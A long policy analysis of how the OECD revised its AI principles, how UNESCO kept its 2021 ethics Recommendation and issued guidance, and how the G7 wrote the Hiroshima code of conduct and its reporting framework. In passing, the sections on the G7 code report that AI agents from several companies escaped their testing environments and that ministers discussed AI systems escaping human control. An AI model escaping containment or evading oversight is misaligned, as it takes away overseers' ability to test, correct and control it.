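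The OECD also narrowed "bias" to "harmful bias", meaning bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination or reinforces stereotypes. This makes the text more precise, because every statistical model has some biases and a developer could not remove them all. But a company can now dispute whether a particular bias is harmful.

### Other priorities and tidying

Several changes had little to do with generative AI. The OECD added "environmental sustainability" because it had become more important since 2019. The review discussed AI systems' energy and water use, their emissions, and what happens to old equipment, and it suggested reading the principle as support for energy-efficient AI. The adopted principle mentions none of this. The OECD was also reviewing a separate Recommendation on information technology and the environment at the time, which may be why it kept the change so short.

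The five recommendations to governments changed in similar ways:

- **Research.** Governments should also support open science and open-source tools, which the OECD considered critical to AI's development so far.
- **Digital ecosystem.** The text now names data, computing power and connectivity, and describes the ecosystem it wants as inclusive, dynamic, sustainable and interoperable. The review went further and suggested national plans for computing capacity, but these are not in the Recommendation.
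- **Policy environment.** Governments should take outcome-based approaches and co-operate so that their rules are compatible with one another. The OECD gave the growing number of AI policies worldwide as the reason.
- **Labour.** Support for displaced workers now includes social protection, and the text mentions the quality of public services. The review cited research suggesting that generative AI could fully affect about a third of occupations, but warned that the evidence was new. It called for more monitoring of AI's effects on jobs, which the Recommendation does not specifically request.
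- **International co-operation.** "Metrics" became "indicators", purely for clarity.

The OECD also changed the headings, replacing "Human-centred values and fairness" with a much longer title that mentions the rule of law, human rights, democratic values, fairness and privacy. In its press release, the OECD (2024) listed privacy first among the challenges that the updated principles addressed more directly. But AI actors' responsibilities in the 2019 text already included respecting privacy and managing risks to it, so the main change is that the word now appears in a heading. This prominence may have some political value, but a company that followed the old principle on privacy would not have to do anything differently.

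The 2024 revision simplified the preamble. The old version listed eight OECD legal instruments and a ministerial statement by title, while the new one refers to OECD standards on privacy, digital security, consumer protection and responsible business conduct. The OECD can now replace any of those standards without making the AI Recommendation out of date.

The OECD corrected "state of art" to "the state of the art" in two principles but missed the same error in a third. The mistake is harmless, but correcting it would take another decision of the Council.

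### What governments asked for and did not get

In the press release, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said the revised principles would help policymakers keep pace "by addressing general-purpose and generative AI". The principles do this through words such as "content" and "misuse". The adopted Recommendation never uses the terms "generative AI", "general-purpose", "foundation model" or "frontier", and nothing in the principles applies only to the most capable models.

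Some governments had wanted more than this. According to the OECD, respondents to its questionnaire suggested:

- assessing whether the principles suit frontier models (the most advanced ones) and foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build);
- adapting the principles to different types of AI;
- writing separate guidelines for developers, users and particular sectors, such as healthcare and finance;
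- developing further standards and ways of checking that systems behave as they should, which one government considered necessary for frontier AI;
- reviewing the principles regularly.

The OECD did not say how many governments made each request, and only a minority may have wanted rules for frontier models. There were reasons to leave such rules out of the Recommendation. Terms for advanced models quickly become outdated, and general wording has let the same five principles cover both a credit-scoring model and a chatbot. G7 leaders had also endorsed a separate code for developers of advanced AI in December 2023, and the OECD members in the G7 may have seen no need to repeat that work.

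Still, the OECD could have assessed frontier models without adding anything about them to the Recommendation. Its review has a paragraph on the rise of general-purpose models and a reference to the OECD's earlier papers, but it does not set out what each principle would require of a frontier developer. That makes it hard to judge whether general wording is enough for these models or merely easier to agree on.

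The revised principles also do not say that AI actors should report incidents to anyone. In 2024 the OECD was already running a monitor of AI incidents based on press reports and working on a common reporting framework, because companies do not disclose many incidents. A commitment to report incidents would have been more specific than most of what governments added.

The OECD has met some of the requests through work outside the Recommendation. The Council had told the committee to report on practical guidance by the end of 2019. It replaced this with an instruction to keep developing such guidance "to meet evolving developments and new policy priorities". Governments had asked for guidance on how companies should check for AI risks in their operations and supply chains. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from the Australian body that promotes the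 OECD's standards for companies, reports that the OECD released guidance of this kind at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. An online tool to help companies compare it with national frameworks was due in mid-2026. The guidance came about two years after the revision, but it addresses the most common complaint about the principles, that they are hard to put into practice.

### When the next review is due

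The 2019 Recommendation required a report to the Council within five years and "regularly thereafter". Since the 2024 revision, the committee must report by 3 May 2029, five years after the revision, and at least every ten years after that. The clause now also explicitly requires the report to consider the text's continued relevance, whereas the old one mentioned only its implementation.

"At least every ten years" is firmer than "regularly" because a reader can tell when the committee has missed the deadline, but ten years is a very long time in AI. ChatGPT appeared three and a half years after the Council adopted the original principles. If the committee reports in 2029 and then takes the full ten years, the next report will be due in 2039, so a comparable surprise in 2030 could come nine years before it. The clause does not provide for an early review when the technology changes.

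Revisions can come before these dates. The Council amended the definition in November 2023 without waiting for the committee's report, and the committee can propose another amendment whenever its members agree that one is needed. The Council also adopts or updates legal instruments often. The OECD counted 15 across all subjects between May 2024 and June 2025, and 16 in the period covered by the previous annual update.

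The review clause requires the committee only to report, so governments would not have to change anything even if a report found serious problems. The copy of the Recommendation that the OECD published in 2026 lists only the revisions of 2023 and 2024. The next report may therefore have to assess wording that predates the spread of AI agents, unless governments revise it sooner.

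## How UNESCO kept its text and issued guidance

UNESCO has not changed the wording of its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence since its General Conference, the assembly of all member states, adopted it on 23 November 2021. It responded to generative AI by urging governments to apply the existing text and publishing guidance on how to do so. The drafters had tried to write a text that would not need frequent revision, and UNESCO's procedure would have made any amendment very slow.

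### A description instead of a definition

UNESCO explains in the second paragraph of the Recommendation that it did not define AI because a definition "would need to change over time". The paragraph instead describes AI systems as systems that process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. This is arguably still a definition, though a loose one. The looseness matters little because no court will apply the text.

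The Recommendation refers to "outcomes such as prediction and decision-making". Like the OECD's 2019 definition, it does not mention generated content, but the words "such as" keep systems that write text within scope. It also lists planning among the typical abilities of AI systems, so the description fits AI agents rather well for a text written in 2021.

Many of the Recommendation's 141 paragraphs are about what AI does to people, and these go out of date more slowly than a description of the technology would. A group of experts wrote the first version between late March and early May 2020, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Shortly afterwards, OpenAI presented GPT-3, an ancestor of the first ChatGPT model. A later consultation on the draft drew more than 50,000 comments. By the time governments adopted the text, it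 addressed several problems that most people noticed only after ChatGPT.

The table compares some of these problems with the 2021 wording. The last column is a judgement.

| Problem | What the 2021 text recommends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that pass for people | Users can easily tell, can refuse, and can ask for a human | Generated text or images that reach people who never used the system |
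| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Guidelines on chatbots and companion robots; research on isolation and addiction | What companies should change in their products |
| Disinformation | Media literacy; respect for free expression in "automated content generation" | What a developer should do about false output |
| Copyright | Research on protecting AI-made works; assessment of effects on owners whose works train AI | Consent and payment |
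| Harm to an individual | Access to the reasons for a decision, and staff who can correct it | False statements that are not decisions |
| General-purpose models | Responsibility according to each actor's role | What a developer owes to businesses that build on its model |
| AI agents | Humans decide when to cede control and stay responsible | How much supervision an agent needs |

The row on copyright is the most striking because the OECD did not add intellectual property to its principles until 2024. UNESCO asked governments only to study the subject, which is less than the OECD later asked of companies, but UNESCO had already seen that training data would be a problem as well as ownership of AI output.

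The Recommendation is also clearer than the OECD's text about who has responsibilities. It lists "end-users" among the AI actors, so it plainly addresses a person who prompts an image generator to fake a photograph of a politician. It is unclear whether the OECD's wording covers such a person.

For someone refused a loan, UNESCO's remedy is stronger than the OECD's, because the applicant should be able to make a case to a designated member of staff who can "review and correct the decision". It is less useful to someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime, because it applies to decisions that affect a person's rights and freedoms, and a chatbot that invents a conviction has not decided anything. "Decision" could be read broadly to include a false accusation, since the accusation affects the person's rights, but a company's lawyer probably would not read it that way. Adding "or output"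 after "decision" would settle the matter.

The proportionality principle has a similar difficulty. Under it, people should justify their choice of an AI method by showing that the method suits "a given legitimate aim". A hospital that buys a chatbot to summarise patients' notes can do this, but the company that trained the underlying model had no single aim.

### Why an amendment would take years

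UNESCO has 194 member states, and its General Conference normally meets every two years. The 1996 edition of UNESCO's *Rules of Procedure concerning recommendations to Member States and international conventions* requires two decisions for a recommendation. The General Conference first decides whether to regulate a subject, based on a preliminary study that the Executive Board has examined. It cannot vote on a text until the next ordinary session.

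The rules fill the time between the two sessions with deadlines:

- The Director-General's preliminary report has to reach governments at least fourteen months before the second session.
- Governments send comments at least ten months before it.
- A final report with one or more draft texts follows at least seven months before it.
- If the General Conference wants a special committee of government experts, that committee meets at least four months before the session and circulates its draft at least seventy days before.

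UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) confirms that the AI text went through every step of the sequence. About 300 participants from 102 member states negotiated the draft online in two five-day sessions in April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). The process took two years from request to adoption, the shortest time the ordinary rules allow.

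The rules have no separate article on revising a recommendation, so a revision follows the same procedure as a new text. For example, in November 2021, at the session that adopted the AI text, member states decided to revise a 1974 recommendation on education for peace and human rights. Governments received a first draft in September 2022 and a second in April 2023. Their experts agreed on the wording after seven days of meetings that summer, and UNESCO's *Draft text of the revised 1974 Recommendation concerning Education for International Understanding* (2023) went to the November session for adoption. The revised recommendation has a new title and fully replaces the old one.

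On this timetable, governments that wanted to respond to ChatGPT could have requested a revision in November 2023 and adopted it in November 2025, three years after the chatbot appeared. The OECD revised its definition less than one year after ChatGPT appeared and its principles after about a year and a half. UNESCO's General Conference last met in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, from 30 October to 13 November 2025 (Permanent Delegation of Germany to UNESCO, *Review of the 43rd UNESCO General Conference in Samarkand*, 2025), so a request at the next session in 2027 would normally lead to a revised text in 2029.

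The rules are more flexible than this suggests. A recommendation needs only a simple majority, so no single government can veto an update, as one can at the OECD. In special circumstances, a two-thirds majority can also suspend most of the rules, including the one that makes the General Conference wait for the next session, so governments could in principle propose and adopt a short amendment within a few weeks. Neither provision helps much if governments insist on consensus, as they did for the education text. A text on AI ethics adopted over the objections of sixty governments would also have a much weaker claim to be a global standard.

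Nothing obliges UNESCO to review whether its AI Recommendation needs changing. The closing sections, on monitoring, use, promotion and final provisions, set no date for re-examining it. The principle on adaptive governance calls for measures that take account of "shifts in technologies", but this refers to how governments manage AI. The monitoring section also covers their policies, not the wording of the Recommendation. The OECD's five-year deadline was more useful because it forced a committee to review the wording of each principle.

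Reports from governments are a partial substitute. The 1996 rules require states to report on what they have done about each recommendation, starting before the next ordinary session. In an evaluation of reporting on its culture instruments, UNESCO (2024) notes that all member states must submit these reports, even on recommendations that are not legally binding. When governments adopted the AI text, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, said the agency would ask them to "report regularly on their progress and practices" (quoted in Beijing Normal University, *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议*). But unlike the revised education text, the Recommendation does not itself ask for reports. Reports on a government's AI strategy also give little information about whether the principles still suit the technology.

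### What UNESCO issued instead

UNESCO first responded on 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared and about a week after an open letter from technologists and researchers called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It called on all governments to implement the Recommendation without delay. It said that the text already provided the necessary safeguards, that more than 40 countries were working with it on national measures, and that states would report on their progress every four years. In effect, UNESCO treated generative AI as a reason to apply the text rather than revise it. This was reasonable for most countries, which had done little with the Recommendation in its first sixteen months, but UNESCO did not examine whether the wording was adequate.

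UNESCO's June 2023 paper *Foundation models such as ChatGPT through the prism of the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* came closer to addressing that question. It used the Recommendation to examine the risks that foundation models posed to work, education, research, democracy and cultural diversity. The method is somewhat circular, like that of the OECD's three papers on generative AI.

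In September 2023, UNESCO published more specific guidance on education, *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research*, by Fengchun Miao and Wayne Holmes. Earlier that year, a UNESCO survey of more than 450 schools and universities had found that fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. UNESCO's guidance proposed seven steps for governments to regulate generative AI, starting with data protection. It also proposed a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in the classroom and called for training teachers.

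Under the Recommendation's paragraph on education, AI in general should support learning "without reducing cognitive abilities". A school could agree with that and still not know whether to let an eleven-year-old use a chatbot. The guidance added an age limit, which answers that question, though the member states had not voted for it.

The Recommendation had suggested both of UNESCO's assessment tools in 2021, so they were not a response to ChatGPT. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. Experts presented Uzbekistan's results during the Samarkand session, according to Xalq so'zi's *Uzbekistan's AI implementation and development strategy reviewed*. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines an individual AI system and is meant mainly for public bodies considering buying one.

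UNESCO can change the questions in both tools without asking the General Conference, so they are a convenient place to add new concerns such as an agent's access to other software, though neither tests whether the Recommendation is out of date. The impact assessment probably suits generative AI less well than the readiness assessment does, since it is hard to assess the effects of a system whose buyer has not decided what to use it for. The Recommendation also suggested a method for evaluating AI ethics policies before and after governments introduce them. The results of those evaluations would be the best evidence for or against a revision, because they could show where harm had happened even though governments had followed the text.

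### The position at the fifth anniversary

The Recommendation's text was unchanged on its fifth anniversary, 23 November 2026. The main event of the anniversary year was UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, held in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) reported that more than 60 ministers and international representatives attended. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reported that UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, said at the opening that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI. She said the forum would look at how to put ethical principles into practice.

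The joint statement from the ministerial meeting likewise stressed the importance of continuing to build on the 2021 text and asked UNESCO to give states, particularly developing countries, more help with national strategies. allAfrica's fairly detailed account of the statement, *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), includes no proposal to revise the Recommendation.

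UNESCO and its partners were still inviting assessments of the Recommendation's effects in the anniversary year. In June, IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), a notice from a research centre that works with UNESCO, asked for papers for a workshop at the forum and called the anniversary an opportunity to take stock of progress in different regions. A four-year reporting cycle that began in 2021 should have produced a first round of government reports by late 2025. A consolidated report on those would be the obvious basis for deciding whether to amend, but it did not feature in allAfrica's account of what the ministers agreed. Aftoleksi (2026), a Greek publication, asked in an anniversary essay how relevant the document still was, and thought that nobody could answer definitively while the race for AI dominance was accelerating. (The essay also credits 194 states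 with adopting the text. The number in 2021 was 193.)

Member states were still willing to adopt new standards. In Samarkand they adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter brain activity. Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025) dates the start of that process to 2019. The AI text already had a sentence on AI-powered neurotechnology, but governments wrote a separate instrument rather than expand it. With the education text, the General Conference completed a recommendation at each of its two sessions after ChatGPT appeared, and neither was about AI in general.

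By then, the United Nations was also seeking measures beyond the Recommendation. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported the day after the anniversary that Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments to agree on safeguards within a year, half the time UNESCO's ordinary procedure takes.

The other complication is that the United States has repeatedly left and rejoined UNESCO. It left at the end of 2018, was not a member when the General Conference adopted the Recommendation, and rejoined in July 2023. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again, effective 31 December 2026. It had also withdrawn in 1984 and stayed out for almost nineteen years. The letter for that withdrawal, reprinted in *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, relied on the withdrawal provision in UNESCO's constitution.

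The legal effect on the Recommendation is close to zero, since the text is voluntary and the United States never voted for it. The financial effect is also limited, as UNESCO put the American share of its total budget at 8%. But UNESCO loses the participation of the government with the most influence over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A revision might be easier to negotiate without the United States, but it would also matter less to the companies whose models made it necessary.

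### Whether guidance was enough

The best argument for issuing guidance instead of amending the text is speed. UNESCO's paper on foundation models came out seven months after ChatGPT and its education guidance about nine months after, while an amendment would have taken three years. Guidance can also follow shifts in the discussion. An amendment that governments requested in 2023 would have been about chatbots, but by late 2025, when they would have adopted it, much of the discussion had moved on to agents.

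Reopening the text would have been risky as well as slow. In 2021, 193 governments accepted that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that life and death decisions should, as a rule, stay with people. They might not all accept those sentences again. A government that disliked them could have used a revision about generative AI to weaken them, and the revision would have added only a few clarifications that most readers can supply for themselves.

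But guidance does not have the same standing as an adopted recommendation. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reports that when journalists asked about the future of a non-binding text, UNESCO officials answered that member states realised the world "needs" the agreement. That answer depends on governments having agreed to the text, and they did not agree to the guidance. UNESCO's signed publications normally include a notice that the views are the authors' own and do not commit the organisation. Under the 1996 rules, UNESCO sends an adopted recommendation to governments so that they can put it before their national authorities, and they have to report on what they did with it. Guidance triggers neither step, so a ministry can ignore the minimum age of 13 without having to explain why.

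Guidance is also easy to miss. Someone who reads only the Recommendation will not learn that UNESCO thinks it applies to foundation models, or how it applies to them.

These objections matter most where the Recommendation gives guidance little to interpret. UNESCO could reasonably leave "prediction and decision-making" unchanged, because "such as" shows that these are only examples, and it could explain in a page of guidance that a chatbot's false accusation should count as a decision. Guidance cannot clarify the responsibilities of developers of general-purpose models in this way, because the Recommendation bases responsibility on each actor's role and does not describe theirs. In 2023 governments therefore had no agreed account of what the companies building the most advanced models should do, and the G7 decided to write one.

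## How the G7 wrote a new code in 2023

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. A different member holds the presidency each year, hosts the meetings and largely sets the agenda. Japan held the presidency in 2023, and the G7's work on generative AI became known as the Hiroshima AI Process, after the city where the leaders met that May. Its main product was a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the leaders published on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and nine days before the OECD changed its definition of AI.

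### From a request for discussions to a code

On 20 May, the G7 leaders told ministers to set up a working group for "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. They did not ask for a code at this stage, but suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign information manipulation and responsible use.

The OECD surveyed the G7 governments and drafted a report on their answers in July and August. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Canada's privacy commissioner told parliamentarians that disinformation came first among the risks, followed by copyright, privacy and bias. The abstract of the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the results as "a snapshot in time" from the first half of 2023.

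On 7 September the G7 ministers published ten possible principles for developers and promised a code based on them (G7, 2023). Over the next seven weeks the drafters strengthened some of the ten and weakened others. Developers were now asked to fix vulnerabilities after release, not merely to "endeavor" to. The principle on sharing information gained a reference to reporting incidents. Watermarking was now expected only "where technically feasible", and alignment with international technical standards became adoption "where appropriate". The drafters also added an eleventh principle, on data and intellectual property. The ministers had left this open in September, even though copyright was the second-ranked concern in the OECD's survey.

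The leaders published the code with a set of guiding principles under the same eleven headings. In September the ministers had planned separate principles for organisations that deploy or use advanced AI. On 1 December the G7 (2023) ministers instead extended the eleven principles to everyone involved with AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and added a twelfth on digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. This saved time, but the principles are a poor fit for organisations that only use AI. A hospital that uses a chatbot, for example, has no model to protect from theft and no watermark to develop. The ministers acknowledged that only developers could apply some of the principles.

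### What developers should do

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven kinds of action that developers should take. These are meant to build on the OECD AI Principles. The table matches each action with the closest part of the OECD's 2019 text, though the matches are approximate.

| Action | What developers should do | Closest OECD principle in 2019 |
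|---|---|---|
| 1. Managing risk | Test systems before and after release, including with independent outsiders | Safety |
| 2. Monitoring after release | Look for misuse and incidents; help outsiders report flaws | Safety |
| 3. Public reporting | Publish test results, capabilities and limitations for each significant release | Transparency |
| 4. Sharing information | Tell other companies, governments and researchers about incidents and dangerous capabilities | None for companies |
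| 5. Governance | Write and publish risk management and privacy policies; train staff | Safety and accountability |
| 6. Security | Protect models from theft, including by insiders | Safety, in general terms |
| 7. Content marking | Use watermarks or similar methods to identify AI-generated content | Transparency, in part |
| 8. Safety research | Give priority to research and investment that reduce risks | Research, for governments |
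| 9. Global challenges | Develop AI for problems such as climate, health and education | Growth and well-being |
| 10. Technical standards | Help to develop and use international standards | International co-operation, for governments |
| 11. Data | Manage data quality; protect personal data and intellectual property | Privacy only |

The OECD text already covered most of the code's subjects. The G7 added detail and asked companies to take on some tasks, such as safety research, that the OECD had recommended to governments.

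The most important addition is testing. The 2019 safety principle called for systematic risk management, but not for outsiders to test a system before its release. Under the code, developers should combine internal and external tests, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They should test at several points in a system's life and "in secure environments". The call for secure environments has become more relevant since AI agents from several companies escaped their testing environments.

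The code also lists what to test for, and the list differs from the concerns that governments had reported to the OECD. It starts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and continues with offensive hacking, the effects of giving a system tools, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Disinformation, the governments' top concern, appears in the sixth of seven items. The G7 didn't explain the order, but several items closely follow the wording of the commitments that the White House had obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. The borrowing served the code well because tool use and self-copying, which mattered little for the chatbots of 2023, matter much more for AI agents.

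Action 4 goes further than even the OECD's 2024 revision, which left out incident reporting. Under Action 4, developers should share information about security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. However, the G7 did not specify which incidents count, how soon developers should report them or to which authority.

The security measures are more concrete and cover a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Under the code, developers should store weights securely, limit who can access them and watch for insider threats. The code refers to "unsanctioned release", so a company can still choose to publish its weights.

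Under the code, developers should mark generated pictures and text with information that identifies the service or model but not the user. They should also try to build tools that let people check whether a system produced a particular item. These measures would help a newspaper assess a suspicious photograph if the developer of the image generator had followed the code and nobody had removed the mark.

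The wording on data and intellectual property is the weakest among the code's eleven actions. Developers "are encouraged" to respect copyright, whereas they "should" have a programme against insider threats. Apart from that encouragement, the G7 only reminded them to comply with the law.

### Why the G7 could move quickly and what it gave up

The G7 needed agreement among seven countries and the EU, compared with 38 members at the OECD and 193 at UNESCO in 2021. The leaders had set a deadline, and Japan had reason to meet it because its presidency ended in December. The G7 could also build on the OECD's principles, rely on OECD staff for research, and borrow from existing company commitments.

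The G7 also made the code easy to accept. It was voluntary, it applied to companies, and each jurisdiction could implement it in its own way. Because it left the question of regulation open, the EU could carry on negotiating its AI Act while the United States relied on voluntary commitments. This probably helped the governments agree at least as much as the G7's small membership did.

The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", without a threshold such as the amount of computing power used in training. This wording does not go out of date, but it is imprecise, so each company has to decide whether it is covered. Under the code, developers should also ensure that their systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", a term the G7 left undefined. The OECD's later questionnaire on the code, the *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), asked companies how they defined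 unreasonable risks, so the companies were setting the standard by which readers would judge them.

The G7 also negotiated the code without China, home to several leading AI developers, or any developing country. Japan tried to make up for this in May 2024 by launching the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the process. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications recorded Kenya, Nigeria, Brunei, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joining later that year. By August 2026 the group had 69 countries and the EU, according to a Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). A parallel Partners' Community had 52 companies and organisations by October.

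The Friends Group has more members than the OECD Recommendation's 47 Adherents, but joining it means less. Its members support a finished text that they did not negotiate, and the text's duties apply to companies mostly based elsewhere. The group helps spread the code and gives developing countries some contact with the process, but no vote on the wording.

### The reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 promised tools to monitor whether companies followed the code. Italy, which held the presidency in 2024, made this its priority and asked the OECD to do the work. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries between 19 July and 6 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD members*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation. The OECD task force that helped to shape the questionnaire included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The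 companies that would answer the questions therefore helped to write them, which probably made the questions easier to answer and less awkward.

The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. Organisations answer open-ended questions about their practices under the code's eleven actions, such as how they identify risks before releasing a system, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD announced the first 19 reports that April in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. They came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese companies, among others. CAIDP, an advocacy group that belongs to the Partners' Community, also lists Fayston Preparatory School in its timeline *Hiroshima AI Process*, though the school does not appear to develop the most advanced AI.

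By the end of 2025 the OECD had published 25 reports. The OECD (2025) found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing. The finding is useful for describing what companies say they do, but they volunteered and wrote the reports themselves.

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It wanted to attract smaller companies, separate the questions for model developers from those for businesses that build on or use models, and cover AI agents (OECD, 2026). According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the questions now fall under seven themes instead of eleven actions, and some combine tick-boxes with written answers so that readers can compare organisations. Organisations can update their reports every year.

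More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, so at least 20 of those that pledged had not yet reported. It had encouraged organisations to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, but later moved that date to 15 January 2027. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the list of pledges, although companies can report without pledging.

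The G7 wrote the code for the handful of organisations that build the most advanced systems, but version 2.0 is open to any organisation that develops or uses such systems. The number of reports can therefore rise without adding any information about the models that worried the drafters, for example if twenty small software companies submit reports. Counting how many of the leading developers report and keep their reports up to date would be more informative.

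Organisations' answers to the new questions on agents have already provided information that the code alone could not. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those described specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight assessed the whole system, including the model and the tools, data and memory available to the agent. This kind of assessment matters most if an agent's risks come from its permissions and surrounding software.

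The framework also overlaps with European law. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, the French research centre CeSIA found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements in the EU's AI Act or its code of practice for general-purpose models. Only 58% of those questions, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, had strong or partial alignment with the EU requirements. A company can reuse some of its EU paperwork for its OECD report, which is public.

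### Whether AI safety stayed on the agenda

AI safety became less prominent after Italy's presidency but returned in 2026. Canada's 2025 presidency focused on the economy. In June, the leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity and launched a plan to help businesses adopt AI, in which the Hiroshima process served mainly to build trust. The UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) summarises the ministers' December commitments as "AI for growth", quantum technologies, competitive digital economies and supply chains. But the ministers also recognised the reporting framework and asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand.

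France put AI security back at the top of the G7's agenda in May 2026, when "Promoting Secure AI" was the first theme of the ministers' declaration. The ministers cited design flaws, cybersecurity weaknesses and misuse for hacking or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and favoured a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks. In June the leaders called for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about the risks of frontier models, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026).

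By October the ministers were discussing AI systems that escape human control. The escapes from testing environments probably contributed to this change since May. The ministers met online on 20 October, and France, as chair, issued a statement on the most advanced models. 春夏冬 reports that it covered unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release, and a co-ordinated way to share information about risks and incidents. These subjects closely match actions 1 and 4 of the code, which the G7 had published three years earlier.

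The October statement also raised the option of a high-level group to co-ordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, which is currently split between digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy channels. A month earlier, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had talked to international counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The ministers had not decided on either idea by October, and in discussion they favoured using existing bodies and the reporting framework.

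### A living document that has not changed

In 2023 the G7 called the code a "living document". Its leaders said on 30 October that the principles and the code "will be reviewed and updated as necessary", with continuing consultation (G7, 2023). Its ministers repeated this on 1 December.

The G7 does not appear to have amended either text since. CAIDP's copy of the Japanese government's list of official documents, which runs to December 2025, contains no revised code. In May 2026 the ministers praised the revised reporting framework but did not mention revising the code. The OECD's post of 23 November 2026 still links to the 2023 version.

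One explanation is that nobody was required to update the code. Unlike the OECD, the G7 set no review date and gave no committee the job, so an update depended on whichever country held the presidency. Each country tends to want an achievement of its own during its presidency, and revising the code written under Japan's is not a very attractive one.

The drafters may also have expected the code to be temporary. They asked companies to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". For companies in the EU, the AI Act has partly taken over the code's role.

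Updating the questionnaire was an easier way to respond to AI agents than revising the code, much as UNESCO found it easier to issue guidance than to amend its Recommendation. It also kept the code stable, so companies did not have to reorganise their policies around new headings. But asking companies about agents does not create an expectation about how to manage them, and the code does not mention agents. A company that builds agents can therefore complete the questionnaire and report no specific practice for managing them without departing from any provision specific to agents.

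The code also does not mention human oversight, or ways to override or shut down a system, and this gap is harder to fill with a questionnaire. The OECD added both subjects to its principles in May 2024, so the older principles now cover subjects missing from the code that the G7 wrote to supplement them. In June 2025, CAIDP asked the G7 leaders for an obligation to terminate AI systems that evade human control. A short twelfth action on oversight and shutdown would be a sensible first amendment, and the October discussion suggests that governments are at least interested in the subject.

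### When a new code is the better route

A new code makes most sense when the new expectations apply to a different group from the old ones. The OECD AI Principles cover everyone who develops or operates AI, including a shop with a recommendation system. Detailed duties to protect model weights and test for help with biological weapons would have looked out of place there, and would have been harder to agree on because many OECD countries have no developer they would apply to. A separate text let the G7 address a few companies in detail without changing the general principles.

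Writing a new code also makes sense when a few governments are ready and a larger body is not. The new code and the revision of older principles can then support each other, and the G7's early agreement probably made the OECD's revision easier. But a new code does not change an older text, so the OECD still had to amend its own definition.

The G7's speed advantage in writing a new code was smaller than it first seems, because it had to find supporters and build a reporting system afterwards. An amendment to the OECD principles takes effect for every Adherent at once and keeps the existing reporting and review arrangements. Companies could not report on the G7 code until fifteen months after its publication. By then the OECD had amended its definition of an AI system and rewritten its principles.

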